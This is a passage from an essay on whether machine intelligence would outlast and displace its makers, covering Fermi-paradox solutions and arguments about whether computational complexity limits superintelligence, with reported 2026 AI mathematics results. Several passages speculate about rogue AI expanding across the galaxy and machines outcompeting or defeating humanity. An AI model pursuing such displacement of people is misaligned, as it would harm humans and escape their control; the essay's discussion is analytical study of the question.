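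Ivliev agrees with Popov about prestige but thinks that rational machines would still want backups, because a single disaster could destroy a civilisation confined to one star system. Ivliev estimates that sending a 10-kilogram probe to another star at 1% of the speed of light takes about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. If p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy the civilisation, V the value it places on its own survival, and c the value it places on the resources the probes would use, then sending them makes sense whenever pV is greater than c. Some civilisations might not value survival in this way, but over billions of years only one would need to for probes to be sent.

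The probes Ivliev has in mind would be small, slow and dormant most of the time. Each might build two or three more, under strict limits, and within a few million years there could be a million or more of them. They would be very hard to see from Earth, but Ivliev thinks some trace of them should have turned up in the solar system. He therefore considers a galaxy full of quiet machines less likely than one where no old civilisation close enough to reach us ever built an industry in space that could run without its makers. That would put the filter somewhere before this stage, but it could be anything from the origin of life to a war fought with AI. The evidence is incomplete, since hardly anyone has looked for such objects and a dead probe the size of a suitcase could lie unnoticed on an asteroid for a billion years.

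Dougan's solution is that the machines never become more than tools. He expects birth rates to fall below replacement in any species that has medicine, contraception and a comfortable life. In his projection for humans, fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman and the population drops to 10,000 around the year 3000. Machines would do more and more of the work, and would stop when the last of their makers died.

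Dougan infers from the silence that machines don't become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonising the universe. This assumes that other species have built advanced machines, which the silence gives us no reason to believe. Machines also wouldn't need consciousness to expand. Bacteria spread without it, and a self-copying probe would need only working instructions. Even if Dougan is right, his account doesn't support the claim that machines take over, because in his scenario they never do.

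### If the first to expand displaces everyone else

Berezin (2018), in *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox*, accepts that civilisations expand and proposes that the first to do so wipes out all the others. It need not intend any harm, just as a construction crew may destroy an anthill simply because the crew has no reason to protect it. Self-copying probes may be even less careful than the people who sent them. The expanding civilisation could be biological or a rogue AI that turns every star system it reaches into a computer. Nobody is left to ask Fermi's question in a place that has been overrun, so anyone who can ask it must live where the expansion hasn't arrived. Berezin concludes that humans are the first and will probably wipe out everyone else.

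This would explain why our solar system is untouched, however common such expansions are elsewhere. It works less well for distant galaxies, because we could see a filled galaxy long before its occupants reached us. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. We could miss expanding civilisations if they travelled so fast that they arrived soon after the light that would reveal them, but Berezin's argument then depends on that extra assumption.

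The argument also depends little on whether makers lose control of their machines. A species with perfect control of its probes could displace its neighbours as thoroughly as a rogue AI could.

### Whether there was ever anyone to hear

Most of these explanations assume that technological species are common and propose something that silences them. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this assumption comes largely from mishandling uncertainty.

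"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an example to show how multiplying best guesses can hide the possibility of an empty galaxy. The chance that a civilisation arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer picks each factor at random from its range, about 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

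When Sandberg and colleagues put their own estimates of the uncertainty into the Drake equation, the average value of N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, was 27 million, but there was a 52% chance that N was below 1. Most of the uncertainty concerns the origin of life. Nobody knows how likely life is to start on a suitable planet, and they think reasonable estimates differ by a factor of at least 10²⁰⁰.

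They then worked out how much the silence should change these figures. If all we know is that 1,000 stars show no signals, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises only from 52% to 53%. If we also accept that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, it rises to 99.6%. Nearly all of the change is in the estimate of how often life begins. The median lifetime of a civilisation is about a million years before the update, and none of the observations they considered reduces it by much more than half. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humans will soon die out.

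Part of that result is built into the method. The formula for settlement depends on N/L, the rate at which civilisations appear, so L cancels out and the absence of settlers can't change the estimate of L. The formula also treats every civilisation as one that will expand. If it included a separate term for the chance that a civilisation ever expands, the absence of settlers would lower our estimate of that chance too, by an amount that depends on how uncertain we were about it beforehand. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion could change if the chance of a civilisation becoming detectable were radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that had begun independently would narrow that uncertainty a great deal, but it would also make a filter in our future more likely.

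Sandberg and colleagues point out that if technological species are common, the self-destruction of 99% of them would do little to resolve the Fermi paradox, because the remaining 1% would still be a large number. An explanation based on self-destruction needs something close to a universal law, and they regard such explanations as highly speculative.

In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) used similar simulations to ask what kind of intelligence we should expect to find. In the main version, artificial intelligence was dominant in 48.2% of simulated galaxies and biological intelligence in 15.7%, while 36.1% had neither. For the observable universe as a whole, artificial intelligence was dominant more than 99% of the time.

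These figures depend heavily on how De Visscher counted. Any galaxy with a detectable artificial civilisation counts as artificial, however many biological ones it also has, on the grounds that machines would spread faster. In another version of the simulation, where machines and biological species last equally long, the typical number of biological civilisations is about 100 times the number of artificial ones. Artificial intelligence still counts as dominant in 48% of galaxies, against 29% for biological intelligence.

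De Visscher also ruled out the possibility that life is extremely rare, because theories that need a universe far larger than the one we can observe are untestable. When he allowed it as a check, about 95% of galaxies were empty. Artificial intelligence remained more likely than biological intelligence, but the probabilities were only 3.5% and 1.5%. He suggests that the sky is silent because the machines have no interest in us and don't waste energy on signals that anyone else could pick up. The simulation doesn't show what happened to the machines' makers.

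### How silence shifts the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change our minds. We take the probability of each hypothesis before the observation, multiply it by the chance of making that observation if the hypothesis is true, and rescale the results so that they add to 100%.

The table applies the rule to three hypotheses: life is rare, machines outlive their makers and expand, or machines perish with their makers. The starting probabilities and chances of silence are invented to show the arithmetic.

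| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of silence if expansion is easy to see | After | Chance of silence if expansion is quiet | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life is rare | 40% | 100% | 69% | 100% | 50% |
| Machines expand | 40% | 5% | 3% | 60% | 30% |
| Machines perish with their makers | 20% | 80% | 28% | 80% | 20% |

If expanding machine civilisations would be easy to see, the silence of the sky almost rules them out. Dick's postbiological universe would then be hard to defend, unless its inhabitants are hard to detect or stay at home. If expansion is hard to detect, the silence changes the probabilities much less, and the probability that machines perish with their makers doesn't change at all.

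In the first case that probability rises from 20% to 28%, but only because expanding machines have become much less likely. The rise doesn't favour Garrett over rare life, since his outcome goes from half as likely as rare life to two-fifths as likely. Silence is a little less surprising if life is rare, because a civilisation that is about to perish might still send out signals first.

To end up 95% sure that machines perish with their makers, someone would have to believe, before looking at the sky, that this is about 24 times as likely as life being rare. Their near-certainty would come from that prior belief, not from the silence. The table also omits species that keep control of their machines and never leave home. Such species would be as quiet as dead ones, so silence barely helps us choose between the two.

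### Whether humans are typical

A different argument starts from our own existence. Dick estimated that only one civilisation in a million is still biological. If so, a civilisation picked at random would almost certainly be a machine civilisation. Ours is biological, so either we are extremely unusual or the estimate is wrong.

The physicist Ken Olum raised a similar problem about size. If some civilisations spread across whole galaxies, nearly all individuals should belong to one of them, so it is strange that we don't. *Too Early?* treats this problem as a generalised Fermi paradox and argues that any account of how life develops must allow for a large region that intelligent life has not yet filled.

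Taken at face value, the argument from typicality is very strong. Suppose someone is 99% sure that Dick's estimate is right, and gives a 1% chance to the alternative that all civilisations are biological and die out without machine successors. The probability of being biological is one in a million on Dick's estimate and 100% on the alternative. Once they take into account that they are biological, they should give Dick's estimate a chance of only about one in 10,000. This result is suspicious because a fact everyone already knew could overturn such a confident belief.

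The result depends on the reference class, the group from which we imagine ourselves being picked at random. If the group is all civilisations, we get the one in 10,000. If it is only civilisations less than a century into their computer age, all of them are biological on Dick's timetable, so our being biological is unsurprising and Dick's estimate stays at 99%. The makers of every machine civilisation would also have once been at our stage. If they had used the first reference class, they would all have wrongly concluded that machine civilisations were very rare.

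There is no agreed rule for choosing the group. One could include only beings that can wonder about their place in the universe, but then it matters whether machines have experiences. If Dougan is right that they never become conscious, a galaxy full of them might contain no observers except their makers, and we would be typical after all.

Corbet argues from typicality that the Milky Way probably contains other civilisations, because ours would be extraordinary if it were the only one. He suggests there are about 100,000, and admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary because it is the midpoint between one and ten billion on a logarithmic scale. But if civilisations are so rare that hardly any galaxy has two, nearly every civilisation is alone in its galaxy, and being alone is typical.

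## Whether hard problems limit the advantage machines can gain

We can't tell how capable machines can become from the fact that we have detected no alien civilisations. The case for succession assumes that machines will far surpass their makers, and some critics dispute this on mathematical grounds. They argue that the tasks that matter become harder so quickly as they grow in size that even a vastly better machine would do only a little better than people.

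In the essay "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam called the idea that a machine could rise to godlike intelligence almost overnight "almost certainly wrong". He argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size, and he built a model of self-improvement on this basis. His main example was computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, applied the idea to jobs. Some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he expected that people able to push back those limits would never run out of work, at least for now.

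### The objection step by step

Neither of them spelled out every step. The essayist Gwern Branwen did so in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, in order to reply. Slightly simplified, the argument has five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks unless they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
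4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It would follow that no single machine matters much. Branwen adds the step that if each machine matters little, all of them together matter little too.

The argument applies more widely than most arguments about machines because mathematics is the same on every planet. A limit of this kind would hold for every technological species, whatever its economy or politics. The arithmetic is also correct for problems whose solution time grows as 2ⁿ, where a machine 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

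Branwen considers all five premises doubtful or false and correctly says that the argument fails if even one is false. Its failure would remove one reason for thinking that machines can't gain a large advantage, but it wouldn't show that they will.

### Exact answers to every input

Hardness results concern the worst inputs, but people who plan deliveries or lay out circuits seldom meet these and can usually tolerate a small error.

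The travelling salesman records show how much this matters. In 2006, solvers finished an instance with 85,900 "cities", which were points on a computer chip. Proving that their tour was the shortest took about 136 years of processing, spread over many machines. In 2025, a team that included Keld Helsgaun, who had found the best Swedish tour, proved which walking route past 81,998 bars in South Korea was the shortest, using travel times on real streets. Nobody has proved which tour of the 1.9 million cities in the world instance is the shortest, but the best known tour is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

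Logic puzzles of the switch-panel kind can be larger still. Engineers often translate planning problems into such puzzles and hand them to a general solver. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites a 2012 paper in which a planner used this method on a satellite-scheduling task. The puzzle had 19.9 million switches and 70 million rules, and the number of possible settings has nearly six million digits. The planner found a valid plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting translation time.

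Programmers have other ways around a hard problem. They can use an algorithm that makes random choices and sometimes misses the answer, and run it many times. If each run misses half the time, the chance that twenty independent runs all miss is about one in a million. They can also change the task. A robot with poor vision can still cross a warehouse if someone paints lines on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that no human driver could use.

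Branwen also noted that a limit might rest on a conjecture that most experts believe but that turns out to be false. This happened in October 2026 to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and had a computer-checked version the next day. Russell Impagliazzo, who had proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told the news agency AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, in an interview that appeared in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent doubter, felt vindicated. Other arguments for a permanent limit on machines could fail in the same way if they rest on an unproved conjecture.

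### Where good answers are also hard to find

The critics can reply that approximation isn't always available. In the switch-panel puzzle, suppose that every rule names exactly three different switches. Setting the switches by coin toss breaks a given rule only if all three land the wrong way, which happens one time in eight, so on average it satisfies 7/8 of the rules. In the late 1990s Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any larger fixed share unless P equals NP, even when some setting satisfies every rule. A superintelligence with limited time might therefore do no better than coin tosses on the hardest large panels.

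Another example involves lattices, which are regular grids of points, often slanted and in hundreds of dimensions. The closest vector problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given target. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, lists a new result on it among those OpenAI announced in August 2026. By translating 3-SAT into the lattice problem, the model proved that in n dimensions it is NP-hard even to find a point within n^(1/400) times the smallest distance, the factor given in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. That factor grows extremely slowly and reaches 2 only in 2⁴⁰⁰ dimensions. But older results had already shown that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed factor, so even a planner willing to accept twice the smallest distance would have no fast algorithm that works in every case.

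Some problems also seem to be hard on typical inputs. If a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends or strangers, the largest group of mutual friends will have about 33 members. Suppose someone then secretly picks 60 people and makes them all friends with each other. Anyone given a list of the 60 can check it by looking at 1,770 pairs, but finding them without the list seems much harder. The well-known fast methods work only when the hidden group has hundreds of members, and many theorists conjecture that no fast method can find much smaller ones. Cryptographers rely on problems with similar properties.

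So the first premise holds for some tasks and fails for others. The objection depends on it holding for the tasks that give an agent power, which nobody has shown. Complexity theory classifies problems that are precisely defined for inputs of every size. Running a company, persuading a voter and winning a war aren't defined this way, so they have no complexity class. Parts of each may resemble an NP-hard problem, as scheduling a company's staff does, but people succeed at these tasks today without solving such problems exactly.

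### Speed, hardware and better rules of thumb

Even where a problem does take 2ⁿ steps, ten or thirty extra items can be more than a slight gain, depending on how many the weaker agent can already handle. Someone working through the 1962 travelling salesman algorithm by hand, at one step a second without sleeping, would need about 85 days for 15 cities. In the same time, a computer doing a billion steps a second could handle 41 cities, which is only 26 more but nearly three times as many.

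People can run the same solver on their own computers as a superintelligence can. Comparing the speed of a brain with that of a chip therefore exaggerates the advantage a machine would have over a person with a laptop. The advantage would be real if machines controlled much more hardware than people did, or if waiting for a person to approve each step slowed the work down.

Branwen objects that Naam's argument holds resources fixed. A capable agent can earn money and buy more computers, and nobody has yet reached a limit on how much computing the Earth can support. But more hardware helps little when a problem's difficulty grows exponentially. If a problem with n items takes 2ⁿ steps, an agent that raises its spending from a million dollars to a trillion, at the same prices, can handle only about 20 more items.

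As far as anyone knows, quantum computers won't remove this limit either. The best general quantum method for blind search needs about the square root of the usual number of guesses, so a search that took 2ⁿ guesses would take about 2 to the power n/2. That could double the size of the problem an agent can handle if quantum steps took no more resources than ordinary ones, but they do. Aaronson (2025), in *My Christmas gift*, expected quantum computers to bring only modest benefits for optimisation and machine learning, and thought even those would take a while to achieve in practice. He saw more promise in simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and in breaking much of the cryptography then in use.

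Branwen quotes a more basic reply to the objection from Scott Aaronson. If P and NP differ, that limits all ordinary computation, plausibly in brains as much as in chips, so we can't use it to predict which would win a contest. To defeat humanity, machines would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better heuristics (rules of thumb that often work but come with no guarantee) than the ones evolution gave us. They wouldn't need a fast method for every problem in NP. Aaronson adds that a proof that P equals NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

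Games are the clearest evidence for Aaronson's point. Myhrvold had cited chess and Go as tasks where machines already did well, but Branwen notices that they are hard in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematics. For boards of any size, working out the winner in Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder. That result doesn't apply to the standard board, because its size is fixed, but the standard board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far too many to search exhaustively. No machine plays Go perfectly, but machines beat every human because humans are much further from perfect play.

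How far heuristics can improve depends on the task, and complexity theory rarely provides the answer. A bound on perfect play doesn't show how far below perfection the best humans are. Arguing that machines can gain only a little therefore requires evidence that people are already close to the limit.

### When a small edge grows

Even if machines are only slightly better at most tasks, Naam's conclusion holds only if small improvements bring small rewards. In a contest, they often bring large ones. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the whole first prize, and a shipping company with a 2% profit margin may double its profit by cutting its costs by 2%.

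Branwen works through an example from chess. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. The standard formula for ratings predicts that a player with an advantage of D points will score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game on average. With D = 476, that is 0.94. If Komodo won each game with a probability of 94%, and the games were independent, it would win at least three games out of five about 99.8% of the time. Carlsen's chance would fall from one in 17 for a single game to about one in 500 for the match. The calculation simplifies a little, since the formula counts a draw as half a win and a score of 94% could also come from 88 wins and 12 draws in 100 games.

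An edge of 94 to 6 is large, though. By contrast, a side that wins 51% of games has only a 51.9% chance of winning a match of five, and it would take a match of almost 7,000 games to raise that to 95%. Small advantages become decisive only when there are many contests, luck averages out and the loser doesn't catch up. Financial markets come close to meeting these conditions. Wars and elections are few, and the losing side can copy whatever worked.

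Long plans magnify small differences in reliability. If every step of a 100-step plan must succeed, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step will complete the plan 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable will complete it 90% of the time. Someone who compared the two agents only on single steps would see a difference of less than one percentage point and might conclude that the second was hardly better than the first.

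Gains can also compound. An investor whose fortune grows 1% faster than a rival's each year will be 2.7 times as rich as the rival after a century, if they start with the same amount and neither spends anything. But the rival may notice long before then, and governments can tax fortunes or break up companies.

Branwen uses brains as an example of diminishing returns that still had a huge effect. A mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat about 760 million, but nobody would call a cat eleven times as clever. Humans have 86 billion, about 113 times as many as a cat, yet animal psychologists keep finding the roots of human behaviour in other species. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still remade the planet. The comparison is loose, because elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, and our hands, language and accumulated culture explain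 much of our impact. It does show that returns can diminish on some measure of ability while the practical consequences keep growing.

The step from one machine to all machines is probably the weakest in the objection. Producing a world-class Go player takes at least 15 years and selection from millions of children, whereas anyone with the right computer can copy a world-class Go program in minutes. Even if each machine were only as able as a good engineer and never improved, a billion of them could do most of the world's engineering. Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment requires only that machines replace people in most jobs for less money, and none of those machines has to solve an NP-hard problem better than a person can.

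### Where the gains do flatten

The objection is strongest where people are already close to the best possible result. If a haulage company's routes are within 0.05% of the shortest, no intelligence can shorten them by more than 0.05%. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful child will draw every game. Machines can gain little in these cases because the task turned out to be manageable in practice, which is almost the opposite of the first premise. Going from a near-optimal solution to the exact optimum can take an enormous amount of computing and gain almost nothing, as with the Swedish instance, which took 85 years of computing to solve.

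Mathematicians can sometimes prove where such a ceiling lies. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* describes two such proofs, which OpenAI published on 24 November 2026, for operations that computers perform constantly. One concerns the multiplication of two square tables of numbers, which makes up much of the work in training AI. The method taught at school needs about n³ steps for tables with n rows. OpenAI's model showed that the best possible exponent for methods that use only arithmetic is exactly 2.25. For tables with 10,000 rows, this would reduce the step count from a trillion to a billion if the constant factors were equal, which is not a safe assumption.

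The other concerns the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies and is essential to phones and medical scanners. The usual method takes about n × log n steps. The new one takes about n × √(log n), and a matching lower bound shows that no circuit of the same kind can do fundamentally better. For a signal with a million samples, the new method cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 4.5, again ignoring constants.

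As Branwen accepts, no agent is omnipotent, and some kinds of progress have a provable limit. But each task's limit has to be proved separately, and a limit on one operation doesn't restrict what an agent can do by combining many. For example, multiplication tables have been perfect for thousands of years, and this hasn't held back engineering.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test of the objection because theorists can say exactly how hard it is. Consider the problem of deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. A computer can check a proposed proof quickly, so the problem is in NP. It is also as hard as any problem in NP, which makes it NP-complete. Without the length limit, the problem is undecidable. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could solve the limited version, fifteen years before anyone defined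 NP-completeness. Aaronson describes the letter as posing what we now call P versus NP.

The objection holds most clearly for blind search, which is useless for finding long proofs. A formal language with 50 symbols has 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, a number with about 1,700 digits. Ten thousand machines that tried every string could reach proofs only about two symbols longer than one machine could reach in the same time.

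In fact, AI moved quickly from helping with proofs to solving famous open problems. In September 2025 Aaronson reported that AI could help a specialist get past an obstacle in complexity theory but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). By August 2026 OpenAI's model had produced its ten results for about $2,000 of computing, according to Zvi. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, at a cost its executives put in the "millions of dollars". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, which had been open since 1859. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*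 quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that, a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

The machines didn't get there by trying strings of symbols. Anthropic has described how a research version of Claude found a partial result connected with the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member who isn't a mathematician asked it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When the same person asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies for a day and a half, and these went much deeper. The two sessions together used 31 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. That is negligible compared with a number with 1,700 digits, so the search must have depended almost entirely on good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

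Hardness in general may have given so little protection for two reasons. First, the theorems mathematicians care about are not the worst cases. They tend to be true for some underlying reason, which a prover can look for. Second, some of the difficulty was social. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expected language models to find easy solutions to more "hard" problems.

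The public record makes machines look more successful than they are, because companies announce what worked. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the August model had also failed to solve other major problems, though OpenAI hadn't spent much on each. The successes show that machines can go well beyond the best humans in an NP-complete field, but not that they can prove any given theorem, and in that sense the objection has not been refuted.

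Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to machines. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each logical step, can reject a faulty proof quickly and with little computation, so machines can practise millions of times and discard their mistakes. Software tests provide a similar check. A plan for reforming a health service has no such check, because the results take years to arrive and people argue about them afterwards. Success at proving theorems is therefore better evidence of how machines will do at tasks with a quick and reliable check than at politics or war.

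Myhrvold's reassurance about jobs now looks doubtful in the field he chose. In the AFP interview that The Standard published, Impagliazzo said AI seemed likely to do much or most of the solving, leaving humans to verify and explain. He said even that role might last only until the following year. Paturi and Williams were more hopeful, and both would still encourage people to enter the field.

### What VP ≠ VNP rules out

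On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof, found by machines, that two classes of calculation called VP and VNP are different. The result, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979, is the closest thing complexity theorists have to a proof that P and NP differ.

The theorem is about two quantities that look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a square table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger square tables, both are calculated from products that each take one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all of these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A table with 13 rows already has more than six billion products, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

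The determinant is quick to compute because subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves it unchanged, so one can clear away numbers until only a triangle is left. This takes fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions for 13 rows, and about 42,000 for 50. Subtracting rows does change the permanent, which lacks the minus signs that make certain products cancel. A method from 1963 computes the permanent in about n × 2ⁿ steps for n rows. For 50 rows, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need almost two years.

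Suppose the rows of a matrix are workers and the columns are jobs, with a 1 where a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere. The permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Finding one such assignment is easy, but counting them all is hard.

VP contains the formulas that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent, and roughly consists of huge sums whose individual terms are easy to write down. Valiant showed that the permanent is among the hardest members of VNP, so if it had a short calculation, all the others would too. The 2026 theorem is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every polynomial, however they are arranged. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Claude's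 proof, about 70 pages and 73,000 lines of computer-checked code, also covers a formula for round trips that visit every town once, and calculations that approximate these formulas in an algebraic sense.

Progress on this question was very fast. According to noze, one of OpenAI's results in August was that computing the permanent takes at least about n² × log log n operations. That is barely more than it takes to read the table's n² entries. Three months later, the lower bound was above every power of n.

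This limit has been proved, whereas the usual claims about NP-hard problems depend on a conjecture. It applies to every possible sequence of additions and multiplications, whether a student, an alien or a superintelligence devises it. It also applies to the models that proved it and to any successors. Because the limit is the same for everyone, it doesn't favour either side, and it doesn't change the gap between them until one of them reaches it.

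There are also ways around this limit. The theorem concerns the exact permanent, but in 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a method that uses random choices to estimate the permanent of any table without negative numbers, as closely as one likes, in polynomial time. A manager could use it, at least in principle, to estimate how many ways there are to assign workers to jobs. The theorem also describes how the number of steps grows as tables get larger, which alone doesn't establish how many steps a table with 50 rows requires.

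### How near an answer to P versus NP is

VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do things that arithmetic formulas can't, such as inspect the individual digits of a number, or compare two values and take different steps depending on the result. A proof that P and NP differ would also have to rule out fast programs that use these operations.

Specialists disagree about how much harder that is. After the results of that week in November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. One reason for such optimism, according to Root.cz, is that many of the new results come from a common framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with more than two dimensions. If machines have found a general tool rather than a series of separate tricks, it may work on related problems too.

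Lance Fortnow also believes that P and NP differ. In June he asked whether AI would prove it, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026). In December he still saw no good approach to a proof, and he stood by an old prediction that he wouldn't live to see one by a person or a machine. Varun Kanade of Oxford takes a position between the two. In RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, he says the November proofs may bring an answer closer, but it will probably need new methods.

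Over one year, forecasts of what AI couldn't yet prove kept failing, sometimes within weeks, which supports Aaronson's view. Fortnow's view also has support, because success on neighbouring problems has misled people before, and theorists have proved that several standard methods cannot settle P versus NP. Of their two forecasts, the one that covers a whole lifetime is bolder, given how quickly machines went from helping with papers to proving Valiant's conjecture.

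P might even equal NP. Twyman reports in *Another AI Breakthrough* that after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, Williams said computer scientists should give more weight to that possibility, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought P and NP still probably differ. Aaronson gives P ≠ NP a 96% chance, which leaves 4% for P = NP.

A proof that P equals NP would refute the objection's second premise in theory, but perhaps not in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet for an input of size 10 it needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha as saying that if P equalled NP, almost all codes would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. The October refutation shows how large the gap between theory and practice can be. Voss's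 *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm beats trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10^10,000 switches.

A proof that P and NP differ would change less than one might expect, because most specialists already assume it and engineers already work around it. Fortnow calls the present situation Optiland, a world where people get most of the benefits they once hoped for from P = NP without P equalling NP. If he is right, machines can already solve useful problems well beyond the limit the objection implies, and a theorem about the worst case wouldn't stop them from solving those problems.

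## Whether building a human-level machine is itself intractable

Before a machine can outperform people at hard problems, someone has to find the program for it. If that search were intractable, the case for succession would fail at its first step on every planet. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that the search is intractable for machines that learn from data, as nearly all leading AI systems do. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists. But they argue that nobody could find it in a realistic time, and that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

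### An engineer with every advantage

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine from examples of what people do. Each example pairs a situation, written as n binary digits, with a behaviour. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented. The finished program may be at most K digits long, and at least one program within that limit would work.

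The standard that van Rooij and colleagues set for the program is extremely low. Let |B| be the number of possible behaviours and |B_s| the number that a person might show in situation s. A program that picked behaviours at random would choose a human-like one with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia's program has to reach

|B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

over situations drawn from the same source as the examples, and the learning method has to produce such a program only with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get more complex, as long as they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

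Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, ten of which are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. If n is 100 and both ε and δ are 1/n², a program passes if its behaviour is human-like 1.01% of the time, and a method is good enough if it finds such a program once in 10,000 attempts. According to the theorem, no method can meet even this standard in polynomial time. This holds even if every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding the program rather than running it.

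### The steps of the proof

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is random strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. The task is to tell whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, given a promise that one of the two is true.

This is harder than it sounds, because labels that follow a simple rule can look random. If a good cipher produced them, someone with the key could predict every label, but they would look like coin tosses to anyone without it. In 2022 the theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would yield fast methods, using random choices, for every problem in NP. Most specialists believe that no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem about Ingenia depends on that assumption too.

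The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that meets the standard.
2. Give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the only correct behaviour. With two possible labels, random choice succeeds half the time.
3. Run the method many times and test each program it produces on fresh strings.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a rule exists. Otherwise answer that there is none.

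If there is a rule, each run has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats 50%. If that chance is one in 100, a thousand runs will all fail only about once in 23,000 times. If there is no rule, no program of the permitted length can do noticeably better than chance, and testing on enough fresh strings will reveal any that got lucky. The procedure takes polynomial time, so a fast method for Ingenia's problem would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

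Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems are "decoys", produced by ending a search far too early. However much these systems improve, they will still be wrong in exponentially many situations. The authors mean this conclusion to apply to language, reasoning and perception as well as to whole minds. Building a mind in parts would not help, because if making the parts and joining them were both tractable, building the whole would be tractable too.

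### Where human behaviour drops out

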